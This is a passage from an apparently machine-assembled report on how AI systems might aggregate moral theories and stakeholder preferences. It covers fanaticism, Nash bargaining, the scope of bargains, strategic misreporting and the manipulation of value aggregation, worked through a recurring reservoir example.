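Designers of artificial agents may not be able to wait for that debate to end. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. One person lies collapsed in the right-hand room. The door to the left-hand room is closed, and there is a 50% chance that the four people who live there are at home. Utilitarianism favours the left-hand room, where the robot would save two people on average, while a duty-based theory favours the person it can see. The credence assigned to each theory represents how much support that theory has among the robot's stakeholders.

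| Room | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Duty-based theory (0.01) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right, as 1% of its stakeholders want. Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, for any initial set of theories and options, adding theories with a total credence of at most k can dictate the ranking. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k, however small.

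Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest evaluations of each option, up to a share k of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. With k at 10%, it drops the duty-based theory and the robot goes left. The other rule picks the option with the highest median evaluation. Trimming resists any group of theories with a total credence of up to k, and the median resists any minority. But under the median rule, a theory with more than half the credence determines the result alone, however much is at stake according to the other theories. They therefore lean towards trimming with a moderate k.

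Their trimming rule can go against a unanimous preference, a defect they don't mention. This can happen because the rule discards whole theories, and not always the same ones for each option. Suppose k is 10% and three theories have credences of 10%, 15% and 75%.

| Option | Theory with 10% | Theory with 15% | Theory with 75% | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −100 | −50 | 0 | −8.3 |
| Y | −48 | −49 | 1 | −11.4 |

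Y is better on every theory, but X has the higher trimmed mean. The rule discards X's −100 but keeps all of Y's figures, because Y's lowest, −49, belongs to a theory with too much credence to discard. Trimming exactly 10% from each end, counting part of a theory where necessary, would fix this.

In a later paper, *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) accept violations of unanimity for another reason. They argue that a theory should get less weight when circumstances make its evaluations unreliable. Their robot is now in a burning hospital in a blockaded country and must save either a patient or a store of scarce insulin. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on a hurried prediction that the blockade will last, so they reduce utilitarianism's weight for that option only.

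This can override a unanimous preference. Suppose saving the insulin is worth 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on the duty-based theory, saving the patient is worth 9 and 1, and the theories have equal weight. The insulin wins by 6 to 5. Cutting utilitarianism's weight to a tenth when scoring the insulin, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1, lowers the insulin's score to about 2.7. The patient's score is still 5, so the patient now wins, although both theories prefer saving the insulin.

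Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They take it to show the limits of aggregation that ignores context. But the unreliable element is the prediction that the blockade will last. The robot could give that prediction a more cautious probability and leave the weights alone, and this approach would never override a unanimous preference.

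### When a stakeholder warns of catastrophe

A stakeholder's voting weight, unlike Heiyau's tiny credence, doesn't measure how likely a view is to be right. Suppose a dam-safety group with 1% of the weight warns that specification A could make the reservoir's dam collapse. The group may well be right, and multiplying its warning by 0.01 would treat its share of the vote as the probability that it is. None of the works on fanaticism discusses such a case, so applying them to stakeholders is this report's inference.

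Rules that resist fanaticism can leave this group with no influence. Trimming at 10% discards its evaluation as an outlier. The Nash rule gives a group with 1% of the weight some protection, but that protection doesn't increase with the danger. For example, the residents' utility for A might fall from 0 to minus a million because A would destroy the town. With 99% of the weight on the operators' side and the fallback at each side's worst result, the Nash lottery would still give A a probability of about 97%. A plain weighted sum would reflect the drop in utility, but it would change just as much if the residents were exaggerating.

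Designers can reduce this problem by separating probabilities from values. Suppose the safety group thinks A has one chance in 100 each year of causing a collapse that kills 10,000 people, and the operators think the chance is one in a million. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year on the group's estimate and 0.01 on the operators'. Inspections, stress tests and the records of similar dams provide evidence about the true probability, and the system should settle the disagreement in its world model by weighing that evidence rather than counting votes. Heiyau's doubt is arguably empirical too, since scientists can study insects' nervous systems.

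If both sides accept an estimate of one in a million, the group may still insist that no amount of revenue justifies any risk to a town. No inspection can settle that part of the dispute, which needs weights or some other rule for combining values. Separating disagreements about values from disagreements about probability will be harder for a new kind of AI system, because there may be no record of comparable failures. The parties' estimates could then remain far apart even after they have shared all their evidence.

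Fear of having no agreement weakens a party in a bargain. Suppose a public with 99% of the weight believes that deploying AI systems without an agreed specification would be catastrophic, while a developer with 1% has little to lose. With the figures from the worked example, the Nash rule gives the developer its favourite specification because the public is so much more afraid of having no agreement. A designer who uses the rule should check Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's inequality for each small party that would do well without an agreement, and change the fallback if that party would dominate.

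### Priorities and limits

A designer could also rank concerns instead of trading one party's against another's. Under lexical priority, as in the self-driving car's rulebook, a lower-ranked concern matters only when the higher-ranked ones don't settle the choice. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses such a ranking in place of credences. Stakeholders who must approve a system can rank moral theories, with ties allowed, and the system uses the ranking when it plans a sequence of actions.

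In one test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, and each has a 25% chance of dying. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4. But if a duty not to steal had strict priority over saving lives, Hal would have to wait, and would probably die.

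Strict priority gives the top party as much influence as an infinite claim does under MEC. Suppose the reservoir's designers give flood safety priority over power generation, and consider three new specifications.

| Specification | Yearly flood risk | Power sold |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.10% | 100 |
| G | 0.09% | 60 |
| H | 0.30% | 110 |

Lexical priority selects G, giving up 40 units of power to reduce flood risk by 0.01 percentage points. The operators would affect the result only when options tie exactly on flood risk, which is rare. An absolute constraint, such as a maximum flood risk of 0.15%, rules out H but leaves the choice between F and G to other considerations, so the operators can have F while the residents keep their protection.

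When a party warns of catastrophe, a constraint is usually the better choice, because it lets a small group secure a limit on the risk without dictating every decision within that limit. The parties' values determine where to set the limit, and evidence about probabilities determines which specifications meet it. The limit can't be zero, because every way of running a reservoir carries some risk of flooding and no specification would qualify.

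## One large bargain or many small ones

A limit on flood risk still leaves many decisions open, such as how high to keep the reservoir in each season. The parties can bargain over each decision separately or over all of them together. Under the Nash rule, that choice can change the result even if everyone's preferences and weights stay the same.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with a case they call Two Binary Choices. Jenny can kill one person or let two others die. She also has $1 million to give away, either to support homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and a common-sense view, which rate her four possible plans as follows.

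| Plan | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

The theories disagree about both choices, but each assigns much higher stakes to one of them. On the utilitarian figures, killing one person scores only 1 higher than letting two die, while reducing extinction risk scores 19 higher than supporting homeless people. On the common-sense figures, refusing to kill scores 19 higher than killing, and supporting homeless people scores only 1 higher than reducing extinction risk.

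In each choice, the two theories rank the two options in opposite orders. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, with equal credences and each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, then under the Nash rule she tosses a fair coin for each. Each of the four plans then has a 25% chance, and the expected result is 0 on both theories.

If she bargains over both choices together, the Nash rule selects the second plan, in which she lets two die and reduces extinction risk. That plan is worth 9 on both theories, which is more than the coin tosses are worth on either. Two bargains that each look fair can therefore be Pareto-dominated when taken together. This can happen with only two theories, whereas a Condorcet cycle needs at least three.

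The joint bargain also selects the second plan when credence is split unevenly, for any credence in utilitarianism from 5% to 95%. Throughout that range, the plan is at least as good as the separate lotteries according to both theories, and better according to at least one.

### The problem of small worlds

Decision theorists call a simplified model of a choice a small world. The grandest world would cover everything the person might do in every circumstance. Nobody can work with a model that large, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory must give roughly the same answers in small models as in the grandest one. No small model is obviously the correct one, so the answers should also agree across a wide range of them. They call this requirement small-world consistency, and the Nash rule fails it.

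The rule fails because a separate bargain leaves out the relative importance of the two choices under each theory. The Nash rule ignores the scale of each theory's figures, so it treats a gap of 1 and a gap of 19 alike when each is considered alone. A joint bargain compares each theory's two gaps on that theory's own scale, so it can favor each theory on the choice where its gap is larger, without comparing units across theories.

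If one unit of value counts equally on both theories, MEC gives the same plan whether Jenny considers the choices together or separately. Killing one rather than letting two die gains 1 on utilitarianism and loses 19 on the common-sense view, for an average loss of 9. Reducing extinction risk gains 19 on utilitarianism and loses 1 on the common-sense view, for an average gain of 9. Jenny therefore lets the two die and reduces extinction risk.

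This works only if the issues are separable and the exchange rate between the theories stays the same from one decision to the next. Issues are separable when the value of each option doesn't depend on the other choice. If the two people who might die were the only researchers who could use the extinction grant, Jenny would have to consider both choices together under MEC too.

Narrow normalisation, which rescales the theories over only the options at hand, violates the second condition. If Jenny rescales the theories for each choice separately, gaps of 1 and 19 become equal and both choices are tied. If she rescales them over all four plans, the second plan comes out best. As Kaczmarek and colleagues point out in a note, the version of MEC that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare with the Nash rule has the same problem when it normalises narrowly. Only a fixed exchange rate, or a broad normalisation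 that supplies one, avoids it.

### Trades across issues

Plant gives a more ordinary example of bargaining over several issues. A student has 40% credence in a theory that prioritises reducing existential risk and 60% in one that prioritises alleviating poverty. She has to choose a career and decide where to donate. On the first theory, her time and money do five times as much good in AI safety as in poverty relief, while on the second they do twice as much good in poverty relief. If she divided her time and money in proportion to her credences, she would have two part-time careers and probably not get far in either. Plant suggests that the theories would prefer to negotiate over both issues, so that she specialises in one career and donates considerably more to the other cause.

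The theories gain here because money is easier to divide than a career. They can't trade favourite issues as they do in Jenny's case, since neither theory places relatively more weight on the student's career than on her donations. Suppose her time and money are equally valuable and a split career achieves half as much as an undivided one. Splitting both then gives the theories 3.9 and 2.4. If she instead works on poverty full-time and gives 60% of her donations to AI safety, they get 4.4 and 3.4.

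Plant responds to the problem of small worlds by arguing that planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts, and that this is no reason to retreat to simplistic rules. This is a fair answer to the complaint that large bargains are impractical, but it doesn't answer the complaint about inconsistency. A person certain of one theory can make separable decisions one at a time without ending up with a plan that her theory ranks below an alternative.

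Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty with the moral parliament. It could meet to choose one dinner, to set a policy for all dinners, or to settle every decision in a person's life. Deciding narrow questions separately misses chances to trade across them, while a single decision about everything "offers little or no practical guidance". They recommend using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are substantial and the options are fairly well defined.

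The difficulty grows quickly with the number of decisions. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a million combinations. Uncertainty about the future increases the number much further. If a person faces five such decisions, each preceded by an event with two possible outcomes, a complete plan has to specify a choice in each of 62 possible situations. There are more than four quintillion such plans.

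Parties may be able to get most of the benefit of one large bargain without listing every plan. When lotteries are available, the option with the highest Nash product also has the highest weighted sum of gains, where each party's weight is its credence divided by its gain from that option. In Jenny's case, both theories have 50% credence and gain 19, so she can weigh their units one-to-one and decide each question separately. A group could likewise estimate an exchange rate from a rough forecast of the decisions ahead and apply it case by case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't propose this use of the rule, and the rate would be only as accurate as the forecast.

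### What an agent is able to decide

Kaczmarek and colleagues, whose moral marketplace theory also uses the Nash rule, offer a principled way to set the scope of a bargain. A theory of moral uncertainty is meant for someone trying to decide what to do, so they propose that a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. They call this view decisionism. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combined plans, so she should bargain over both choices together and adopt the second plan. Nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of a long life, so the grandest world is almost never the right model.

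This gives the right answer for Jenny, but the principle needs to be more precise. Jenny could also decide only whether to kill, and decide about the donation later. Decisionism settles her case only if it requires her to use the largest plans she can decide on, which Kaczmarek and colleagues seem to intend but don't state. They also don't specify what being able to decide on a plan involves. A person might clearly be able to decide on a plan for the next month and clearly not on one for the next 40 years, with no sharp boundary in between. What the Nash rule recommends can depend on where the line is drawn.

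The reply also answers only part of the original objection. It explains why one small world is the right one to use, which answers the charge that the choice is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the answer in that world approximates the answer in a larger one. Someone who can plan only a year ahead may make ten yearly bargains that are jointly dominated by a single bargain covering the decade. Perhaps nobody should blame her for missing a plan she couldn't have formed, but every theory she believes possible would still rank her ten bargains below the single one.

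A large bargain is also worth making only if something ensures that the agent keeps to the plan it decided on. Suppose Jenny adopts the second plan and lets the two people die on Monday, then bargains afresh over the donation on Friday. Under the Nash rule, she would now toss a coin between reducing extinction risk and supporting homeless people. The expected result is −0.5 on utilitarianism and 9.5 on the common-sense view. Jenny has already given up the option utilitarianism favoured on Monday, and the coin toss provides only half of the expected benefit that was meant to make up for it, so the result is worse on utilitarianism than if there had been no trade.

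### One specification or case-by-case decisions

The designers of an AI system face a similar choice of scope. They can set one specification for the system's whole policy or let stakeholders settle disputes as they arise. The works on moral uncertainty don't make this comparison, so the rest of this section is inference from their results.

Suppose the reservoir's operators and residents disagree about the water level in two seasons. Power prices are highest in the dry season, and floods are most likely in the wet season. All the proposed levels respect the agreed limit on flood risk. The table shows how much each side gains, on its own scale, from choosing the level in each season.

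| Decision | Operators' gain | Residents' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-season level | 1 | 4 |
| Dry-season level | 4 | 1 |

If both sides have equal weights and a fallback of zero, bargaining over each season separately leads to a coin toss for each season, and each side can expect to gain 2.5. A specification that covers the whole year can let the residents choose the wet-season level and the operators choose the dry-season level, so that each side gains 4.

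The drawback is that the parties have to foresee what will matter. Suppose climate change brings dangerous storms to the dry season, so that the residents' gain from choosing the dry-season level rises from 1 to 6. Under the old specification, they still get only 4. Separate coin tosses would give them 5, so they would have been better off without the trade. A new bargain covering both seasons would let the operators choose the dry-season level in only five years out of six on average.

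The parties can provide for changes they foresee. For example, the specification could lower the dry-season level whenever forecast rainfall passes a set threshold. But for each such clause, the parties must imagine the event and agree on what should follow. In the designs that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the world model must also represent the event, or the verifier can't check whether the system responds as the clause requires.

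Settling each case separately lets people respond to events they didn't foresee, with better information than they had at the start. But it rules out the trade between the seasons unless one side trusts the other to return a favour. Plant notes that repeated dealings can build that trust, because each party can withhold its help later. A company and a residents' association that meet every year may be able to trade informally in this way, but millions of chatbot users can't, because they never meet and may not use the chatbot again.

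A reasonable compromise is to bargain once over the issues that people can foresee and usefully trade against one another, and to agree on a procedure for everything else. The safety limits should not be open to bargaining.

### Systems that can commit to very large plans

Kaczmarek and colleagues rely on human limits to keep bargains small. An AI system might be able to compare far more plans than a person can and commit itself to one that covers decades of decisions. If a bargain should cover everything the agent is able to decide on, such a system's bargain should be much larger than a person's, and may approach the grandest world that Kaczmarek and colleagues expected people to avoid.

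This would let the system find trades that no committee would notice, and fewer of its decisions would be jointly dominated. But an upgrade that let it plan further ahead could change what it ought to do today, even if no stakeholder had changed their mind. In Jenny's case, an agent that could consider only one choice at a time would toss two coins, and a more capable agent with the same credences would not.

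For an AI system that serves stakeholders, though, it isn't obvious whose abilities should count. The stakeholders choose the plan that the system carries out. A residents' association can't meaningfully agree to a plan with a billion branches, even if the system can compute every one. If decisionism applies to groups at all, the scope should probably depend on what the stakeholders can understand and decide on together. The system could still search for good trades and present a few in a form that people can check.

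Very large plans also affect more people who have no part in the bargain. The present residents might give up flood protection 50 years from now in return for cheaper power today. They would all gain, but future residents would be less protected from floods. A bargain can therefore get worse for outsiders as its scope grows, even if it is Pareto-optimal for its parties.

### Reopening the bargain

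Newberry and Ord leave open the question of when a moral parliament should repeal its earlier policies. The question is hard because a party that expects its rivals to reopen a bargain has less reason to make concessions. Suppose the reservoir operators accept the residents' choice for the wet season, but the residents might reopen the agreement before the dry season and force a coin toss. The operators gain 4 if the agreement holds and 2 on average if it doesn't. Separate bargains would have given them 2.5, so the trade is worth making for them only if the chance of reopening is below 75%.

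Bargaining afresh whenever the weights change can also leave everyone worse off. Gustafsson describes a person who is evenly split between two theories and knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but not which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 60%. She then chooses between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory selects the first option whichever theory the argument supports, and so does range normalisation over the two options. If a given theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument supports it, so this policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory. Always choosing the compromise is worth 4. Gustafsson doesn't apply the case to the Nash rule, but Nash bargaining after reading the paper, with each theory's worst result as the fallback, is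 worth about 3.6 on each theory.

She could avoid this by committing to the compromise before she reads the paper. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore new moral evidence, and that there is no reason to privilege the time at which she commits over later times. He concludes that MEC may still be the best approach even if its exchange rates are arbitrary, because it avoids the problem as long as those rates stay fixed.

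The first objection is weaker for stakeholders. Suppose an election is equally likely to give the operators or the residents 60% of the votes on the reservoir's board, and the winner will choose between the same two kinds of option. Each side can expect (5 + 1)/2 = 3 without a commitment and 4 with one. Unlike a compelling argument, the election result isn't evidence that the winner's preferences are correct, so the board can keep the commitment without ignoring moral evidence. The board might still owe something to the voters, but both sides have good reason to bind it before the election.

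Stakeholders, unlike moral theories, can also have obligations to one another. Operators who have kept the water low all winter because of an agreement can fairly complain if the residents abandon it in spring. If either side could reopen the agreement by announcing new preferences, each would also have an incentive to do so once the other had made its concession.

Gustafsson's second objection still applies when the parties to the bargain change. Suppose farmers move into the valley and need water in the dry season. They never agreed to let the operators choose the dry-season level, and holding them to that agreement forever would let the first arrivals divide up everything. But if each new arrival can reopen the whole bargain at once, nobody can rely on it.

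Timing can reduce this conflict. If the agreement runs for one full year at a time and the parties review it after the dry season, each side will have received its half of the trade by the time the farmers join. Reviews should happen when nobody is still waiting for something in return for a concession. Trades that take decades to complete need stronger protection or compensation for whoever has already given something up. The parties shouldn't have to wait for the review to act on new evidence that the system is breaching a safety limit, because the limit was never part of the trade.

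## Where people differ from theories

When farmers settle in the valley and join the yearly review of the reservoir's specification, someone has to decide how much weight they get. The farmers may exaggerate how much water they need, and they can refuse to accept the result. Nothing similar happens when a person starts to take a new moral theory seriously. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the bargaining between theories "only metaphorical", so they could leave these matters aside, but the designer of an AI system that serves many people has to address them.

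### What a weight measures

Credences should follow the evidence, so a person who concludes that a repugnant theory is almost certainly false can give it almost no influence. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) ask what governments should do when citizens disagree about morality. They suggest that a high credence in a deeply racist view may be irrational, but that reasonable people can differ widely over libertarianism, consequentialism and duty-based theories.

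A stakeholder's weight has a different basis from a theory's. A resident with racist views loses as much as her neighbours when her house floods, so her views are no reason to discount her preference for a wide safety margin against floods. But simply counting what people want would also count her wish that the flood sirens sound only in certain streets. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that a society's values can include "torture puppies every other Saturday" if any member holds that view.

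The designers can reject the resident's wish about the sirens and still count the resident's other preferences in full. To do so, they need a standard that doesn't come from counting preferences, such as a rule that protection can't depend on race.

### Splitting one party into several

Under My Favourite Theory, dividing utilitarianism into ten versions can make egoism the theory to follow. The Nash rule avoids this because it uses credences as exponents. A theory with a gain of x and a credence of a + b contributes x^(a+b) to the product. Splitting it into two copies with credences of a and b leaves the product unchanged, because x^a × x^b = x^(a+b).

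The same arithmetic works for stakeholders if the parts of a group must share its weight. Suppose the operators have half the weight and reorganise as three companies with a sixth each. The three companies each gain the same amount, x, from a given specification, so together they still contribute x^(1/2), and the rule still selects specification B.

The result changes if the designers give every group an equal weight. The three companies and the residents then have a quarter each, so the operators' side has 0.75. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the rule selects A with probability (0.75 − 0.7)/0.3, or one-sixth, and B with probability five-sixths. The operators' expected utility rises from 0.7 to 0.75, and the residents' falls from 0.7 to about 0.58. With nine companies, the probability of A would be two-thirds. The residents could respond by founding an association for every street,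 and each side's influence would then depend on how many groups it could register.

Making groups with identical preferences share one weight would stop this, but it could be unfair to real people. Two copies of a theory are still one theory, whereas two villages that want the same flood margin have more people than either village alone. The exponents only ensure that the weights of identical parties add up, and don't determine what the total should be.

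Weighting groups by size also has a problem, because the result depends on whom the designers count. If the operating company has 50 employees and 4,950 people live downstream, the residents have 99% of the weight and the rule selects C with a probability of about 97%. The result would be very different if the designers also counted the households that use the power. It is probably safer to set the weight of each broad interest before any groups register, then divide that weight among the groups by membership, though someone still has to list the interests.

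### Speaking for people who are absent

Kira has some credence in a view that counts all animals, so the clams' interests have some influence on what she eats for dinner, even though clams take no part in the decision. When stakeholders decide, the interests of clams or of children born in 2080 have no influence unless someone represents them.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from everyone an AI system will affect. When designers can't ask all of them, they can question a representative sample, as some citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. Neither method reaches people who don't exist yet. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that others may have to represent small children and non-human animals.

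A language model could also represent people who are absent. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to list everyone involved in a situation, treat them all as present even if the story says they are not, and simulate a negotiation between them. But the model has to guess what absent people would want, and they can't correct its guesses.

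Human trustees have the same defect. Unlike current residents, future residents can't vote out a spokesman who misrepresents them. A power company might sponsor a trustee for future generations who argues that they will mainly need cheap electricity.

It is also hard to decide how much weight the trustee should have. If 10,000 people live below the dam at any one time and it will stand for five generations, four-fifths of the people it affects are not yet born. Weighting by numbers would let the trustee outvote everyone alive, while a token weight would barely protect future people. For serious harms, a fixed limit on the risk that one generation may leave to the next seems better than either, because it doesn't depend on how many future people there will be.

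### Stakeholders can lie

Anyone unsure what utilitarianism implies about a case can work it out from the theory. A person may fudge the answer, as Kira might if she badly wanted the pie, but then she would be deceiving herself. But the operators have a reason to deceive others, because only they know how much they would dislike a compromise.

Suppose both sides have equal weight, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the residents report honestly. The table shows what happens when the operators, who value B at 0.7, report a lower value.

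| Operators' report for B | The Nash rule selects | Operators really get | Residents really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (the truth) | B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | A with probability 1/6, B with 5/6 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.31 | A with probability 28%, B with 72% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | A or C, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the operators report 0.4, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A seems to raise their utility by 1.5%, while lowering the residents' by 1%. The rule therefore shifts some probability to A. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats losses like the residents' as externalities, meaning harms that one participant's misreporting imposes on others.

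Lying too much backfires on the operators: if they report a value below 0.3 for B, it appears worse than some lottery between A and C, so the rule drops B and they end up with 0.5. The same happens if both sides report 0.4. Each side does best to exaggerate if the other is honest and to be honest if the other exaggerates, so both may risk exaggerating and lose a compromise they prefer.

A weighted sum can be easier to exploit. If the operators have 55% of the weight and both scales run from 0 to 1, B scores 0.7 and A scores 0.55 when everyone reports honestly. If the operators report B as worth 0.4, its score drops to 0.535, so A wins and the residents get nothing.

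Economists have studied such lies since the 1970s. Nash assumed that each bargainer knows the other's preferences. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, asked what happens when bargainers choose which utility functions to declare. As Kıbrıs (2002) summarises the result in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, if everyone knows how each person ranks the outcomes, and nobody can credibly claim to enjoy risk, then each does best to declare as little risk aversion as possible, whatever the other declares.

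Suppose two people are dividing $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. One is neutral about risk, so her utility is x for x dollars. The other is cautious, so his utility is √x. If both report honestly, the Nash rule gives him only about $33. If he claims to be neutral too, he gets $50. Both therefore claim to be neutral and split the money equally, whatever their true attitudes to risk.

Here the lie does little harm and protects the cautious person from accepting poor terms. The operators tell the same kind of lie when they report B as worth 0.4, because they are claiming that a 40% chance of A would be just as good. But the reservoir case has no equal split of a single good to fall back on.

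When two people bargain over several goods and their preferences are private, no single lie about those preferences is always best. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied the equilibria, in which neither person can gain by changing only their own declaration. Some of these equilibria divide the goods as a competitive market would if both people had started with equal shares.

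Kıbrıs extended this work to public goods, such as a flood margin shared by neighbours, which everyone enjoys in the same amount. There, the reassuring result can fail even with two people, because some equilibria leave both worse off than another available outcome would.

### Rules that nobody can cheat

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently in the 1970s that when there are three or more options and chance plays no part, a strategyproof voting rule either makes one voter a dictator or prevents some options from ever winning.

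Lotteries help only a little. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) describes Gibbard's later result that only one strategyproof voting rule, Random Dictator, treats all voters alike and always selects an option if everyone ranks it first. Random Dictator lets one randomly drawn voter decide. At the reservoir, it would toss a coin between A and C. B would never win because neither side ranks it first, even though each side would be 0.2 better off with B than with the coin toss.

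Lederer looks for rules that rely less on chance by requiring honesty only from voters with certain preferences. One such rule selects an option for certain if all but one of the voters rank it first, and otherwise selects the first choice of a randomly drawn voter. Suppose eight of ten voters rank B first, an operator ranks A first and a resident ranks C first. The operator values A at 1, B at 0.7 and C at 0. If he is honest, his expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. If he pretends to like B best, B wins for certain and he gets 0.7.

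This lie harms nobody, and even the resident gains, but it shows why the approach has limited use for compromises. The rule guarantees honesty only from voters who rate their second choice no higher than midway between their first and last, which excludes people who value a compromise highly.

Decisions about a single quantity are more promising. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) contrasts averages with medians. Suppose five stakeholders want the water kept 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 metres below the rim of the dam. The average is 4. The person who wants 5 can report 10, which raises the average to 5. The median is 3, and she can change it only by reporting less than 3, which would move it further from 5.

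The median loses this advantage when several quantities depend on one another. Suppose three stakeholders say how many million dollars to spend on repairs, on sirens and in total. One answers 5, 0 and 5, another 0, 5 and 5, and the third 0, 0 and 0. The medians are 0 for repairs, 0 for sirens and 5 in total, which do not add up. According to the 2026 paper, requiring both consistent group judgements and immunity to manipulation leads to another impossibility result.

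Some AI developers already combine people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare an AI system's outputs, and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), people who supply these comparisons become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. The survey adds that the usual method of combining answers can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

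Under a Borda count with three options, a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1. If three operators and two residents vote honestly at the reservoir, A gets 6 points, B 5 and C 4. If the residents pretend to prefer B to C, B wins with 7. If the operators anticipate this and rank B last, A wins again. Strategic voting therefore depends on guessing how others will vote. Lederer notes that this takes resources, which people have in unequal amounts. A power company, for example, can afford better polling than a residents' association.

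Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, under one existing method, a single strategic participant can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole by exaggerating a preference about some feature of the outputs that nobody really cares about. But in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k participants achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, because it has to follow one participant or choose between two fixed options.

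These are worst cases, and they don't show how often real participants lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that estimates each person's preferences separately and takes medians, using cautious estimates where data are thin. It gives people little reason to lie, as long as the system can adjust each relevant feature independently. At the reservoir, selling more power generally means accepting more flood risk, so the guarantee would not apply.

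In practice, a designer may do better to rely less on what stakeholders report and more on evidence that can be checked. For example, the company's accounts would show roughly how much revenue B costs it, and they are harder to falsify than a number on a questionnaire.

### Manipulating the count itself

Baum argues that work on voting has focused too much on dishonest votes. Anyone who combines a society's values has to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. People can manipulate each decision, either while designing the system or later.

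| Decision | During design | After design |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values count | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| How to measure values | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How to combine values | Gerrymander | None listed |

These examples are extreme, but milder versions could happen at the reservoir. The operators could buy the houses nearest the river, so that the people most afraid of floods move away before the survey. They could ask whether residents support "affordable power". The designers could draw districts that put most of the flood plain in one seat.

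The weight a moral theory deserves depends much less on who is alive than the weight given to a group of stakeholders does. Killing every utilitarian would not make utilitarianism any less likely to be true, but an AI system that follows the values of everyone currently alive would then give utilitarianism less weight. Baum warns that such a system could even create an incentive for the killings.

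Influencing people's values isn't always wrong, and Baum gives the example of teaching ethics. Telling residents what the last flood did may change their preferences as much as a misleading advertisement would, so designers need a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Baum argues that they can't derive this standard from the society's combined values, because the standard affects what those combined values are. This objection has no technical fix, so designers remain answerable for some moral judgements of their own, however many people they consult.

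### A compromise that nobody agreed to

Suppose the weights are fair, everyone has reported honestly, and the designers install B overnight without telling anyone. Each side gets 0.7. Unlike a moral theory that someone follows only in part, the residents might well have a complaint, since a company has changed the flood risk to their homes without their agreement. They could sue, protest or move away.

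The calculation also changes when people leave. If the residents who most dislike B move out, B will look more popular in a survey of those who stay, even though nobody likes it more than before.

Barrett and Schmidt connect this concern with moral uncertainty by asking whether such uncertainty supports public reason liberalism. On this view, governments may enforce only laws that they can justify to every reasonable person.

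Giving every reasonable person a veto over laws would prevent a government from enforcing unjustified ones, provided that at least one reasonable person is right about each law. But it would also block many good laws, and this argument for the veto doesn't account for how much harm either mistake would do.

Barrett and Schmidt therefore also argue that an objection from a reasonable person is some evidence that a law is wrong. They add that enforcing a law over such objections is bad in itself according to some plausible theories and good in itself according to none. Similarly, many theories imply that unjustified coercion is a serious wrong, but no theory implies that failing to coerce is wrong in itself.

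The case becomes stronger if a law only has to be tolerable. Suppose two people both think having no law would be disastrous. Each has a favourite law that the other also considers disastrous, but both find a third law acceptable. Only the third law can be justified to both. Someone with about 50% credence in each person's moral view would probably choose it too, to hedge against disaster. In this case, respecting disagreement and acting under uncertainty lead to the same compromise.

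Bargaining among theories and bargaining among stakeholders differ in how they treat beings whom some people don't count morally. Barrett and Schmidt consider a tax on meat that some reasonable people reject because they think animals have no moral status. Factory farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, so even 5% credence that the killing is wrong makes it disastrous in expectation. Waiting for everyone to agree to the tax would then carry a grave moral risk. The same problem arises with people in the far future.

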